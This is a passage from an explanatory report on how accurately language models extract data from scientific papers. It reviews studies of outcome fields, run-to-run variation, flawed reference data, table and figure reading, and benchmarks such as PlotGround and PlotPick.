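Medical studies show a similar pattern. In the sepsis test by Oami and colleagues, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro filled in 82 to 92% of background fields without error, but only 28 to 81% of outcome fields. The scoring rules exaggerate this gap, because a background entry counted as error-free if about 80% of its information was correct, while an outcome entry needed every number to be right. In the test on knee surgery papers, which applied one standard to all fields, both models got every basic study characteristic fully correct, but only 69% of the fields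 about the repeat operation.

Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, tested Elicit, a commercial research tool built on language models. It was right every time on study design and patient characteristics but only 73% of the time on variables specific to the review. Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues (2025), in *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, tested Elicit on 20 randomized trials. They found that 95% of its entries on treatment effects only partly matched the human reviewers' entries, mostly because Elicit's had less detail.

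Outcomes are difficult to extract partly because a paper contains many similar numbers. A trial usually has one country and one design. But if it measures pain in two groups at three time points, and reports results both for all patients and for only those who completed treatment, it has 12 mean pain scores. A review might need just two of them, and any of the other ten would look plausible in their place.

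Some entries also require calculation. In the test by Li and colleagues, one model listed separate bone density values when the review needed their combined mean. A model may also collect only some patient characteristics, because they are often scattered through a paper's text without standard wording.

People also struggle to extract outcomes, with error rates as high as 77% in earlier work cited by Carroll and colleagues. A model's errors on these fields may come partly from a confusing paper or an unclear definition of what to extract. Jansen and colleagues found higher accuracy in reviews that described their variables in more detail, which fits the large benefit of tailored prompts.

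A model can also find the right passage and draw the wrong conclusion from it. Macnamara describes a 2024 study in which ChatGPT and Claude rated the risk of bias in randomized trials. ChatGPT was right 97% of the time about whether clinicians knew which treatment each patient received, but only 57% of the time about whether the researchers had properly randomized patients to groups. Claude's accuracy ranged from 80% to 98%. In 57% of the wrong ratings, the model had correctly identified the reasons for a rating but still chose the wrong rating.

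One exception to this pattern is *An Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Umbrella Review of Eating Disorder Meta-Analyses (2020–2025)*, which summarizes 220 earlier reviews and checked its AI-assisted extraction on 25 of them. Of 1,075 entries, 92.8% were correct. Accuracy was 94.6% for effect estimates but 90.2% for the number of studies, even though the number of studies sounds easier to extract. Entries for a standard checklist on the quality of reviews were 96.6% accurate. Effect estimates were probably extracted well partly because the source documents were meta-analyses, which normally state their main pooled result prominently. The checklist probably helped by breaking a broad judgement into specific questions.

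A particular tool may also have trouble with facts that people find easy to extract. Lagisz and colleagues found that Elicit often missed funding statements, even though journals usually put them in a standard place. It also treated a mention of ethics approval as evidence that the researchers had registered their study plan in advance. On 26 simple fields that two people had each extracted, the people disagreed on 1.9% of the entries from the test papers, while Elicit's answers differed from the reference data on 10.6%.

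### Different answers on different runs

An accuracy figure usually describes a single run, but the same model may give a different answer the next time. Lagisz and colleagues studied this with papers from seven reviews in the life and environmental sciences. For each review, they used eight papers to develop the prompts and another eight to test them. They revised each prompt up to five times, stopping once Elicit answered correctly for at least seven of the eight development papers. Prompts for 70 of the 90 fields reached this standard.

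Only 48 of those 70 prompts reached it again on the new papers. Some of this decline was expected, because eight papers are too few to identify a good prompt reliably. A prompt that is right 80% of the time has about a 50% chance of getting at least seven of eight correct, and several attempts make a lucky pass more likely. A review team that tunes its prompts on a few papers should therefore expect lower accuracy on the rest.

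The researchers then repeated the test from different user accounts, with the same prompts and PDFs. Of 536 values, 476 (89%) were the same in both runs. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 86.6% to 85.6%, but 19 entries changed from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. Two runs can have nearly the same accuracy but contain different mistakes, so checking the entries from one run doesn't confirm the entries from another.

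Elicit's supporting quotations varied much more between the two runs than its values did. Only 200 of the 536 quotations (37%) matched, while 248 (46%) differed and the rest were missing from at least one run. The abstract gives 46% as the share that matched, apparently a mix-up of the two figures. Two different quotations can both be right, since a paper may state the same fact in several places. But someone who checks an entry against its quotation may see different evidence depending on the run.

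A change to the software had a larger effect. In May 2025, Elicit made a "high accuracy" mode the default for all users. When Lagisz and colleagues repeated the test in June, only 77% of the values matched the original ones, and accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.1%. The decline was just short of statistical significance in their test, which treated the two runs as unrelated samples even though both covered the same entries. Sixty entries went from right to wrong and 26 from wrong to right, which would be unlikely if the new mode were just as accurate. Elicit doesn't publish technical details of its models, so users can't easily tell what changed.

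These tests left out the numbers for calculating effect sizes, because papers often report them in tables or figures that the researchers' subscription to Elicit couldn't read. Models may well extract outcome data less consistently. Oami and colleagues ran their three models in three sessions, two to six weeks apart. The models gave consistent answers for 76 to 91% of background entries but only 45 to 66% of outcome entries. Those models date from 2024, and the team used the public chat websites, where they couldn't control the model version or the randomness settings.

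The Sonnet 4.6 protocol includes a similar test of a newer model. The researchers plan to extract data from 25 trials and repeat the extraction after a week and after a month, using the same prompts and turning off the model's memory of earlier chats.

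## Why accuracy scores depend on the reference data

When a model's entry differs from the reference data, the score usually counts it as the model's mistake, even if the person who made the reference entry was wrong. Answer keys for AI benchmarks also contain wrong answers, which affect scores similarly.

### Agreement and accuracy

Let *m* be the model's true error rate and *r* the error rate of the reference data. Suppose the errors are independent, so the model is no more likely to fail where the people failed, and the two never contain the same wrong value. They then agree only when both are right, and the expected agreement is

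(1 − *m*)(1 − *r*).

If the model is wrong 3% of the time and the reference data 10% of the time, agreement is 0.97 × 0.90, or 87.3%. The model appears to be wrong 12.7% of the time, more than four times its true rate. In 1,000 entries, the expected counts are:

| Model | Reference data | Entries | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 873 | Agree |
| Right | Wrong | 97 | Disagree |
| Wrong | Right | 27 | Disagree |
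| Wrong | Wrong, with a different value | 3 | Disagree |

The model is right in 97 of the 127 disagreements. Even a perfect model would score only 90% against this reference data. The score also understates improvement. Cutting the model's error rate from 3% to 1% removes two-thirds of its mistakes but raises its score only from 87.3% to 89.1%.

Researchers who know the reference data's error rate, *r*, can calculate the model's error rate, *m*, as 1 − agreement / (1 − *r*). But the result is very sensitive to *r*. With 87.3% agreement, the model's error rate is 5.1% if 8% of the reference entries are wrong, and 0.8% if 12% are.

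### Errors that the model and the reference data share

The formula holds only if every mistake causes a disagreement. If the model and the person enter the same wrong value, the entry counts as correct. This always happens when both are wrong in a yes-or-no field. It can also easily happen when a paper's abstract and table give different numbers, or when the wrong number is more prominent than the right one.

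If all 30 of the model's errors in the same 1,000 entries are also among the 100 errors in the reference data, agreement rises to 93%, although neither the model nor the reference data has become more accurate. The 70 remaining disagreements are all human errors. A researcher who checked each disagreement against the papers and corrected the reference data would then give the model a score of 100%, even though all 30 of its errors would still be in the table.

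Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare a new diagnostic test with an imperfect older one. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an invented example in which the old test detects half of people with a disease and the new one detects 80%. If the tests miss people independently, the new test finds 80% of the cases the old one detected, which is its true rate. If they tend to miss the same people, with a correlation of 0.4, that figure rises to 96%.

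In data extraction, the same effect can inflate recall. If the people preparing the reference data overlook a value in a footnote and the model overlooks it too, the omission doesn't lower the model's measured recall.

### The human errors that Claude 2 exposed

The early test of Claude 2 that found a 4% error rate also shows how much the reference data can matter. In *Data Extraction for Evidence Synthesis Using a Large Language Model*, Gartlehner, Kahwati and colleagues (2023) took ten published trials of psoriasis drugs from a finished systematic review. They asked the model for 16 items from each paper, 160 in all, including the number of patients and the main result. One person had extracted the reference data and another had checked it.

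In *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, 2024), researchers checked the source paper wherever Claude and the human-entered reference data differed. They found 21 minor errors in the reference data, such as a standard deviation recorded as 1.1 years instead of 11.1, and corrected them before scoring Claude. Against the corrected data, Claude got 154 of the 160 items right, or 96.3%. If the 21 errors were all in different items that Claude had right, its score against the original data would have been only about 83%.

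Claude made fewer errors than the people, but one of its six errors was major. For the main result of one trial, it reported the figures for a different dose in one group and apparently invented the figures for another. The researchers repeated the extraction twice, four weeks later, with accuracies of 96.9% and 95.0%. They counted seven major errors across the three runs, six of them in the repeats.

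The correction method also favours a high score. The researchers checked the papers only where the two sets of entries disagreed, so the checks could raise the score but not lower it. In medical testing this method is called discrepancy analysis. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to evaluate tests without a perfect reference, notes that experts usually advise against it because it gives biased estimates. Rechecking a random sample of the matching entries would have shown whether shared errors were common.

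Too few items were missing from the papers to show how often Claude would invent data for a field that should be blank. Only 3 of the 160 were absent, and Claude correctly reported all three as missing.

### When both answers are acceptable

Some disagreements with the reference data don't involve an error. *Hallucination vs interpretation* (Long, Boscardin and colleagues, 2025) had models answer 17 questions about each of 187 papers on AI in medical education, and compared the answers with a published review. The questions ranged from a paper's title to the researchers' reason for using AI.

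GPT-4o and the human reviewers disagreed on 769 of the 3,179 answers (24.2%). In 330 of these cases, both answers were complete and justifiable. GPT-4o's answer was clearly inaccurate in 48 cases (1.5% of all answers), and the reviewers' answer was clearly inaccurate in 139 (4.4%). Most of the other disagreements involved missing detail or a choice between neighbouring categories.

Two of the researchers also answered five of the questions again for 30 papers. Their answers matched the original human ones no more closely than GPT-4o-mini's did. When people agree this poorly on a question, a model may score low mainly because the question is vague. Gartlehner describes similar cases in medical reviews, where one team extracted results for all the patients assigned to a treatment and another only for those who followed the protocol, because the instructions didn't specify which to use.

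### How tests inflate a model's score

The low error rate that Long and colleagues found for GPT-4o may be an underestimate. They revised each prompt until the models' agreement with the human answers stopped improving, then measured agreement on the same papers. This favours wording that happens to suit those papers, as did Lagisz and colleagues' tuning of their Elicit prompts. If a team tries five equally good prompts, each right 90% of the time, on the same 100 entries, the best of the five will typically score about 93 or 94% by chance.

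The usual safeguard is to lock the test set by setting some papers aside before anyone writes a prompt and using them only for the final score. In the Claude 2 test, the researchers didn't do this and developed their prompts on three of the ten papers. The effect on the overall score was probably small. Even if all six errors were in the other seven papers, accuracy on those seven would be 94.6%.

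*Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment* describes prompts that consistently matched expert ratings on a small pilot set but were only about 75% accurate on the validation set. The researchers suggest the prompts may not have generalized well, though experts also often disagree on these ratings.

Few studies report locking the test set before tuning the prompts. *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, by Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues (June 2026), examined 229 studies that tested language models on 440 tasks, including data extraction and paper selection. For 99.8% of the tasks (all but one), the study didn't report this safeguard, though some teams may have locked their test sets without mentioning it.

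Other basic details were often missing too. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means complete reporting, the studies averaged 0.30 for details of the model, without which nobody can repeat the test. They averaged 0.12 for information about a study protocol, a plan written in advance. Without a protocol, a reader can't tell whether the researchers chose their measures or scoring rules after seeing the results. Yet for 64.8% of the tasks, the researchers claimed that the model outperformed whatever they compared it with.

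A model's training data may also have included the answers. Long and colleagues found that GPT-5 agreed with the published review more closely than the other models did on several questions. On two questions that required judgement, it agreed with the original reviewers more closely than the second set of people did. The researchers concluded that GPT-5's training data had included the review, and excluded the model from the rest of their analysis.

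Memorised answers are especially misleading because they can include the reviewers' mistakes. The model's answers then match those errors in the reference data, so checking the disagreements won't expose them. Using reviews still in progress, as the 2025 trial of AI-assisted extraction did, reduces this risk because their tables aren't yet public. Gartlehner notes that nobody knows how much such contamination has raised published scores.

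The grader can also share errors with the model it grades. If a model misreads a confusing table, the same model or a closely related one may misread it again when grading the answer. Long and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to check the answers from GPT-4o and the human reviewers against the papers. OpenAI made both models, so GPT-5-mini may have accepted some of GPT-4o's mistakes, which makes the comparison of 1.5% with 4.4% less certain.

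Even an independent grader needs to be more accurate than the model it grades. In the test by Li and colleagues, human reviewers disagreed with about 4% of Gemini's grades. That matters little when the model being graded misses a quarter of the numbers, but it would make a true error rate of 3% almost impossible to measure.

Human graders can also miss errors. Challener and O'Horo looked at the results of the o3 trial that reported 100% accuracy. The trial's graders had scored one participant's summary of a vaccine study as accurate, despite two errors. The summary gave April 2022 as the start of enrolment, although the month in the study's title is August. It also described 309 patients as vaccinated when they were the study's case group, the people who had the disease.

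### Comparing whole workflows

Some researchers object that no extraction method is free of errors, so AI shouldn't have to be. Cochrane's training slides give an error rate of 14 to 16% even when two people extract the data independently. Lizheng Shi, a professor at Tulane University, argues in AJMC's *Who Gets to Decide the Gold Standard in AI-Systematic Literature Reviews* (2026) that reviewers already tolerate some error from people, and that a transparent, well-documented process could itself serve as the gold standard.

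Documentation can't replace an accuracy test, because a well-documented process can still record the wrong treatment group. But Shi's point about human error is a good reason to compare complete workflows on the same papers: people working alone, people using AI, and AI working alone. If independent judges then resolve the disagreements, no workflow's entries serve as the answer key.

This design also handles shared errors better. If the human and AI workflows both enter the same wrong value, the judges may never see it. Both error rates will then be too low by the same amount, so the difference between them stays correct.

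Comparing methods on the same papers also accounts for how difficult the review is. In preliminary results that Gartlehner presented in 2024, people working alone made errors in 6.5% of entries in one review and 15.4% in another. With AI assistance, the rates were 5.5% and 13.6%. Error rates differed far more between reviews than between methods, so a good workflow could miss a fixed accuracy target on a hard review while a worse one meets it on an easy review.

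Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews, is setting up such a comparison in a study called CESAR. *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan. The study borrows its design from COVID-19 drug trials in which several treatments shared one control group and researchers could add or drop treatments along the way. In CESAR, the control is a team working without AI, and the treatments are AI tools that either assist people or do the work alone.

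Cochrane plans to run its new AI study on about 15 updates of its own reviews, starting with two commercial tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge. It has five more tools in reserve, which should help with the common problem that a model is often out of date by the time its test results appear. The researchers will also run the fully automated tasks ten times in one day to see how much the results vary. The study's leader says in *What makes Cochrane’s new AI study innovative?* (Gartlehner) that the study will be the first to measure how the tools' errors change a review's findings and conclusions.

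The field has no agreed standard for "good enough", but the researchers still had to decide when to drop a tool. Gartlehner's presentation *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* gives the limits for data extraction. A tool fails if its recall is below 90%, if the upper end of the confidence interval for its recall is below 98%, or if more than 3% of its entries contain major errors.

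The recall limits come from a survey of what users expect, and they may be higher than people can reach. In the 2025 trial, people working alone had a recall of 86.5%, which would fail the 90% limit if CESAR measures recall the same way. CESAR could therefore drop a tool that does better than its human control group.

Gartlehner, who leads the study, works at RTI International, a research institute that invested in one of the tools, Nested Knowledge, in 2024. Gartlehner reports no personal stake in either company. The study's protocol, published in 2026, contains no results, and Cochrane still listed the study as ongoing in September.

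## Reading numbers from tables and figures

Many of the numbers that a review or database needs appear only in tables and figures. A number's meaning in a table depends on its row and column. In a figure, the number usually isn't printed, so the reader has to work it out from the position of a bar, point or line. Reading the adjacent row or column of a table, or slightly misjudging a position in a figure, can produce a wrong number that looks normal.

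### How table errors happen

Suppose a trial reports pain scores for two groups at two times. The top header row has two merged cells, "Treatment" and "Control", each spanning two columns. Below them, the four columns read "6 weeks", "12 weeks", "6 weeks" and "12 weeks", and the scores are 4.1, 3.2, 4.8 and 4.6. Some text formats, such as Markdown, don't support merged cells. If the conversion software writes each merged header once without leaving a blank cell after it, "Treatment" ends up above the first column and "Control" above the second. The treatment group's 12-week score, 3.2, now looks like the control group's, which was really 4.6.

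A range check would miss this error because neighbouring columns often hold the same kind of quantity in the same unit. It would also miss the swapped survival times from the IPSOS trial.

Other features of tables cause similar shifts. A cell such as "12.4 (3.1)", a mean with its standard deviation, may split in two and shift the rest of the row to the right. A blank cell may disappear and shift the rest to the left. Footnotes can alter a number or its meaning. A raised "2" after 14 can turn the value into 142, and a note that the value excludes some patients may sit at the bottom of the page, far from the number. In the SciEx tests on virus papers, Li and colleagues found that irregular headers led to mismatched fields and missing values, and that their system had trouble combining related variables from several tables.

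A model can also misread a table that reached it intact. In one example from *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026), a model should have given "Best Supporting Actress" from the "Award" column but gave "Nikkan Sports Grand Prix (Fall)" from another column. In a second example, a model listed every row of a table except one. In medical reviews, Kosuri and colleagues traced about 5% of the disagreements they examined to values taken from a neighbouring column or the wrong group of patients.

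Copying the digits is no longer the main difficulty. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026), which collects results from machine learning papers, compared six open models on ten papers. The models generally agreed on the numbers but differed in which rows they extracted and what they called the methods.

One possible remedy is to identify the rows before reading the values. Kosuri and colleagues' platform first extracts the few columns that name each row, such as the drug and dose, and then fills in each row with a separate request. This should keep values from ending up in the wrong row, but the benefit is unproven. When the researchers compared their full pipeline with a single prompt, the three models' average scores on table forms differed by less than 4 percentage points in either direction. For GPT-5.5 on one set of trials, the full pipeline scored almost 10 points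 lower.

### Tests of table extraction

*Benchmarking Table Extraction from Heterogeneous Scientific PDF Documents* (Soric, Manolescu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 methods on about 86,000 pages. Each method had to find the tables on a page and reproduce their contents. The table below gives F1 scores for five of the methods. The content score gives partial credit for cells that nearly match, and it drops when a method misses or invents a table.

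| Method | Finding tables, arXiv papers | Content, arXiv papers | Content, biomedical papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonkeyOCR | 97% | 79% | 85% |
| Mathpix | 95% | 79% | 84% |
| Docling | 90% | 72% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42% | 34% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 20% | 35% |

The top three are specialized document tools, and even they did noticeably worse on the arXiv papers, which cover many fields and layouts. The two general-purpose models did badly on those papers largely because they almost always returned a table, even for pages without one. Only 14% of the arXiv pages contained a table, compared with all of the biomedical pages. A test with only pages that contain tables would not have detected these invented tables.

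The scoring also required each table's location on the page, which GPT-4.1 often gave only roughly. When Soric and colleagues matched tables by their text instead, GPT-4.1's detection score rose from 46% to 68% on the biomedical papers but barely changed on the arXiv papers. Much newer models had replaced both GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by December 2026.

Similarity scores like these can also miss the errors that matter most. *Beyond String Matching* (Horn and Keuper, 2026) gives the example of a parser that turned 1.12 into 112 and −2.8 into 2.8. Each error drops only one character, so the score hardly falls. Harmless differences, such as "N/A" for a dash or a repeated header in place of a merged one, can lower the score far more.

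Horn and Keuper had three people rate 518 extracted tables against the originals. Two standard similarity scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.68 and 0.70, while the best language model judge reached 0.93. That comparison may favour the judge, because a language model had pointed out possible differences to the human raters. Still, a content score of 79% doesn't mean 79% of the numbers are right.

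### From a mark to a number

Figures are harder to read than tables. In *From Papers to Property Tables*, Rameshbabu, Luo and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to extract data from 30 papers on how metals break apart under shock. They checked 11,967 entries and accepted a number only if it was within 0.5% of the reference value. Accuracy was 94.9% for entries from text and tables, but 83.5% for entries from figures. People read the reference values for those figures off the same plots, so some disagreements may be human errors.

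Plot digitization, which recovers the numbers behind a chart from its image, takes five steps:

1. Locate the panel. A scientific figure often contains several plots, and the number may be in only one of them.
2. Match the legend. The colour or shape of a mark shows which group or material it represents. Li and colleagues found that models had trouble when several panels shared one legend.
3. Calibrate the axes. This means finding the positions of at least two labelled ticks and deciding whether the scale is linear or logarithmic. Old scans may cut off the scale, and some labels, including those in some battery papers, leave the quantity itself unclear.
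4. Locate the mark, such as the top of a bar or the centre of a point. Crowded points can hide one another.
5. Interpolate, which means calculating the value from the mark's position between two ticks.

A model that picks the wrong panel or misreads the legend reports a real value for the wrong item. Mistakes in the later steps produce a value that isn't in the data, though it may be close to the right one.

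For the interpolation, let the two ticks have values *v*₁ and *v*₂ and lie at pixel positions *p*₁ and *p*₂. If the mark lies at position *p*, its fraction of the distance between them is

*f* = (*p* − *p*₁) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁).

On a linear axis, equal distances represent equal differences, so the value is

*v* = *v*₁ + *f* × (*v*₂ − *v*₁).

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the value is

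*v* = *v*₁ × (*v*₂ / *v*₁)^*f*.

*PlotGround* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that read 300 from a logarithmic axis when the true value was 252.59, which made its answer 19% too high. If each decade (a factor of ten) on the axis were 200 pixels long, the model would have misplaced the point by only 15 pixels. To stay within 5% of the true value, it would have to place the point within about 4 pixels, and to stay within 2%, within less than 2 pixels. If the nearest labelled ticks were 100 and 1,000, a model that located the point correctly but mistook the axis for a linear one would read 462.

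On a linear axis, misreading a position by a given number of pixels causes the same absolute error everywhere, so the relative error is largest for small values. If 200 pixels cover the range from 0 to 100, a misreading of 2 pixels changes the value by 1. That is an error of 1% for a bar at 100 but 20% for a bar at 5.

### A test on real scientific figures

PlotGround, released in October 2026, tests these skills on real figures whose authors have published the underlying data. Zhang and colleagues started with 37,635 biology preprints from 2025 that had supplementary files, and found machine-readable tables in 10,540 of them. AI agents running Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 matched figures to tables, recalculated the plotted values and wrote questions, such as one about the average number of head twitches at a dose of 1 mg/kg. The agents kept a panel only if they could link its marks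 to the data without guessing, and they rejected panels that printed the exact values.

This produced 1,205 questions. Four people checked them all by reading the values off the figures with WebPlotDigitizer, and a fifth reviewed the 131 questions they flagged. The reviewers rejected 86 questions (7.1%), for reasons such as an unreadable figure or a calculation they couldn't verify. That left 1,119 questions from 1,066 preprints.

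Zhang and colleagues gave sixteen models the full figure and one question at a time. These are the results for seven of them:

| Model | Within 5% of the true value | Within 2% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.8% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.1% | 60.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.6% | 49.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.5% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision Exp | 28.6% | 17.0% |

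Even the best model was off by more than 5% on about 140 questions and by more than 2% on about 290. All sixteen models gave a number for every question, so a user would not have seen a blank or a refusal where a reading was wrong. Every question had a readable answer, though, so the test doesn't show whether the models would decline to read an illegible figure.

Tightening the error limit from 5% to 2% lowered the models' scores by 11 to 24 percentage points. Image resolution may partly explain the drop. The researchers shrank large figures to 1,600 pixels on the longer side, so each panel in a row of four would be at most 400 pixels wide. At that size, an error of one or two pixels can exceed 2%.

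The models also tended to answer with the value of a nearby tick. In one bar chart, the axis labels stopped at 4, but a bar extended visibly past the last gridline to 4.99. Eight of the sixteen models answered exactly 4, and only three answered 5. Such errors are hard to spot in a table because 4 is an ordinary value. A model's accuracy therefore depends partly on how close the true values are to the ticks.

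Every model did worst on either scatter plots or volcano plots, which are scatter plots that show the size and statistical significance of many effects. Both require the model to find one labelled point among many.

Accuracy on ordinary papers is probably lower. The agents chose large, uncrowded marks, and only 3,894 (17%) of the 22,541 panels they examined met their criteria. They also dropped a question if their own reading of the figure differed from the calculated value by more than about 15%. This was meant to remove faulty questions, but it may also have removed figures that models find hard to read. On the other hand, models newer than GPT-5.6 Sol were available by December 2026 and may be more accurate.

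### Synthetic charts and generous scoring

Many other tests use synthetic charts, which software draws from known data. *PlotPick* (Carstensen, 2026) describes a tool that uses general-purpose models to extract data from batches of figures. Carstensen compared such models with DePlot, a small 2023 model that only converts charts into tables, on two sets of synthetic charts, ChartX and PlotQA.

The first version of the paper, from May 2026, reported that all six general-purpose models beat DePlot on both sets. Carstensen has since withdrawn that claim. For 427 of the 529 PlotQA charts, the scoring program had made a silent misattribution by reading the wrong axis. It compared the models' answers with the years that labelled the bars instead of their lengths, so a model could score well by copying the years. The results had looked plausible, but GPT-5.4 nano's reported score fell from 86.3%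 to 56.7% in the corrected version.

In the corrected version, all nine models tested on ChartX scored higher than DePlot, with F1 scores of 79.1 to 96.0% against 74.3%. Much of their lead came from box plots, because DePlot returned only one value for each box. On PlotQA, the result depends on how close an answer has to be to count as correct:

| Model | Within 1% | Within 2% | Within 5% | Within 10% |
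|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% | 86.0% | 89.2% | 90.1% |
| DePlot | 82.8% | 85.1% | 87.0% | 87.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.8% | 83.0% | 89.0% | 92.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 53.3% | 64.9% | 74.0% | 77.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.4% | 55.9% | 70.2% | 75.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores highest with a 10% tolerance but trails DePlot by 8 points when the tolerance is 1%. Claude Haiku 4.5's score drops by almost half at the tighter tolerance. DePlot's training data included other PlotQA charts, which may explain some of its precision.

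The scoring is also generous in other ways. It checks whether the right numbers appear in the output but not which group they belong to, so a model that swaps the treatment and control groups can still score 100%. For PlotQA, the program scores each row and column of the model's table and keeps the best match. For ChartX, it also gives credit for digits in labels, such as years. Digits found only in labels make up 4% to 50% of the reference numbers, depending on the chart type.

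Scores also depend on which charts are tested. On part of ChartX, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 91.2% on the six chart types that Carstensen reports and 67.4% on the other twelve. Carstensen chose the six because they are common in science, but made the choice after seeing some results. Synthetic charts also tend to lack the crowded legends, multiple panels and odd axes of real figures. Carstensen didn't test PlotPick's prompt, default model or method of finding figures, so none of these scores measures PlotPick itself. Carstensen also warns that a person must check every value PlotPick extracts.

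People also make many errors at this task. Carstensen cites a study in which two people read values from figures in randomized trials. When they estimated by eye, their numbers agreed with the trial authors' data 66% and 69% of the time. With digitizing software, they agreed 75% and 73% of the time and worked almost twice as fast. The study used different figures and perhaps a different standard, so these rates aren't directly comparable to the models' scores.

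### When an error of 5% matters

A 5% error is harmless if someone only wants to know which of two materials is much stronger, or whether a result is roughly as large as the text claims. Some fields accept even larger errors. The dark matter limits that Yuan and Ramanathan collect span many orders of magnitude, so their accuracy standard allows a factor of two. Of the 281 comparable curves from the Claude Fable 5 agent, 79.4% met that standard, compared with 24.3% of 218 curves for Claude Haiku 4.5. These percentages don't account for how much of the mass range each curve covered.

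Small errors matter much more when someone subtracts one reading from another. In Carstensen's example, two groups have means of 20.0 and 22.0, and the standard deviation is 5. The standardized mean difference, the gap between the means divided by the standard deviation, is 2/5, or 0.40. If the model reads the first mean 5% too high and the second 5% too low, it gets 21.0 and 20.9, and the standardized difference becomes −0.02. If the errors are reversed, the standardized difference becomes 0.82. All four readings would count as correct at a 5% tolerance, but the effect could nearly vanish or roughly double.

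Ratios are less sensitive to reading errors, but errors in opposite directions can still add up. If the numerator is read 5% too low and the denominator 5% too high, the ratio is about 10% too low. A true ratio of 1.08 would become 0.98, reversing the apparent direction of the effect.

Error bars are especially difficult to read because their length is the difference between two nearby positions. Suppose a bar has a height of 20 and its error bar, which shows the standard error, ends at 21. The standard error is 1. A model that reads the end as 22.05 is off by 5%, but the standard error becomes 2.05. A meta-analysis that weights studies by the inverse square of the standard error would then give this study about a quarter of its proper weight. The model must also work out what the error bar represents, because standard errors and standard deviations are drawn the same way. In a group of 25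 patients, the standard deviation is five times the standard error. PlotGround's questions cover bar heights, points, lines and box plots but not the lengths of error bars, so its scores are weak evidence of how well a model does this task.

Converting a value after reading it from a figure can also magnify an error. Volcano plots, which supply 24% of PlotGround's questions, usually show statistical significance as −log₁₀ of the p-value. If the plotted value is 8, a reading of 8.4 is within 5%, but the p-value it implies is too small by a factor of 2.5.

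Averaging repeated readings can reduce random errors, but it doesn't help if the model follows the wrong line every time.

### Using the data behind the figure

The best way to avoid digitization errors is to take numbers from source tables instead of figures. To test this, Zhang and colleagues rewrote 500 of their questions to remove any mention of a figure. A Claude Sonnet 5 agent then answered them using the paper's text plus the figures, the source tables, or both.

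| Material given with the text | Within 5% | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures | 90.0% | $0.41 | 139 seconds |
| Source tables | 97.4% | $0.11 | 51 seconds |
| Both | 98.2% | $0.12 | 51 seconds |

The agent gave 50 wrong answers with the figures and 13 with the tables. With the figures, it typically enlarged the panel and measured pixel positions with code, which is slow but can be precise. Among the answers within 5% of the correct value, the median error was 0.39% with the figures and 0.001% with the tables. When it had both, the agent opened a table for 492 questions and a figure for 20.

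The comparison somewhat favours the tables, because Zhang and colleagues calculated the correct answers from those same tables. Sonnet 5 had also written the original questions, so it may have been more likely to choose the same columns again. Even so, reading a stored number is bound to be more precise than estimating it from an image.

The reviewers found eight figures that conflicted with their own source data. In one, the data put a bar at 8.28, but the published bar ended at about 7.7. In another, the labels on the survival curves didn't seem to match the data. GPT-5.6 Sol's readings matched the figure in all eight cases. The researchers couldn't tell which version was right, so they left these questions out.

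Comparing a model's reading with the source data could therefore help find mistakes in published papers, but most of the alerts would be false. Eight conflicts in 1,205 questions is a rate of about 0.7%, while GPT-5.6 Sol's readings are off by more than 5% about 12.5% of the time. At those rates, 1,000 readings would produce around 130 alerts, about 7 of them real conflicts. The true conflict rate may be higher, since the agents had already dropped questions with large disagreements.

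If there is no data file, the PDF may still contain the coordinates of each plotted line, because many plots are vector graphics. Software can read these coordinates directly, so image resolution doesn't limit the precision, but the software still has to calibrate the axes and choose the right line. Yuan and Ramanathan's fixed pipeline looks for data files uploaded with the paper and for vector graphics, and uses a language model only to identify which line shows the result.

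An accurately traced curve can still give the wrong result. The pipeline extracted 124 points from a vector graphic in a paper on dark photons, which its authors later withdrew, and followed the plotted line correctly. But it didn't apply a statistical adjustment that was described in the paper and included in the official result. Its curve typically differed from the official one by about 7%. The Claude Fable 5 agent, which accounted for the adjustment, was off by about 1%.

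Rameshbabu and colleagues built a similar order of preference into their prompt. The model looks for each value in the text and tables, then tries to calculate it from other reported values, and reads it off a figure only if both fail. It also records which method it used, so later users can treat values from figures with more caution.

For many papers, figures are still the only source of the numbers. Among the preprints with supplementary files that Zhang and colleagues collected, only 28% included a machine-readable table, and the agents often couldn't confidently link the data to a particular plot. Yuan and Ramanathan recommend that physicists publish their limits in machine-readable form and state the conventions and assumptions explicitly.

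## Labelling datasets with language models

Suppose a political scientist wants to know whether one party's speeches are more negative than another's. The corpus contains 50,000 speeches, too many to read. The researcher writes a codebook, which defines the category and gives rules for doubtful cases, such as whether criticism of a policy counts as negative. For each speech, a program puts the codebook and the text into a prompt, and a language model returns a label. The labels then go into a statistical analysis, usually as if they contained no errors.

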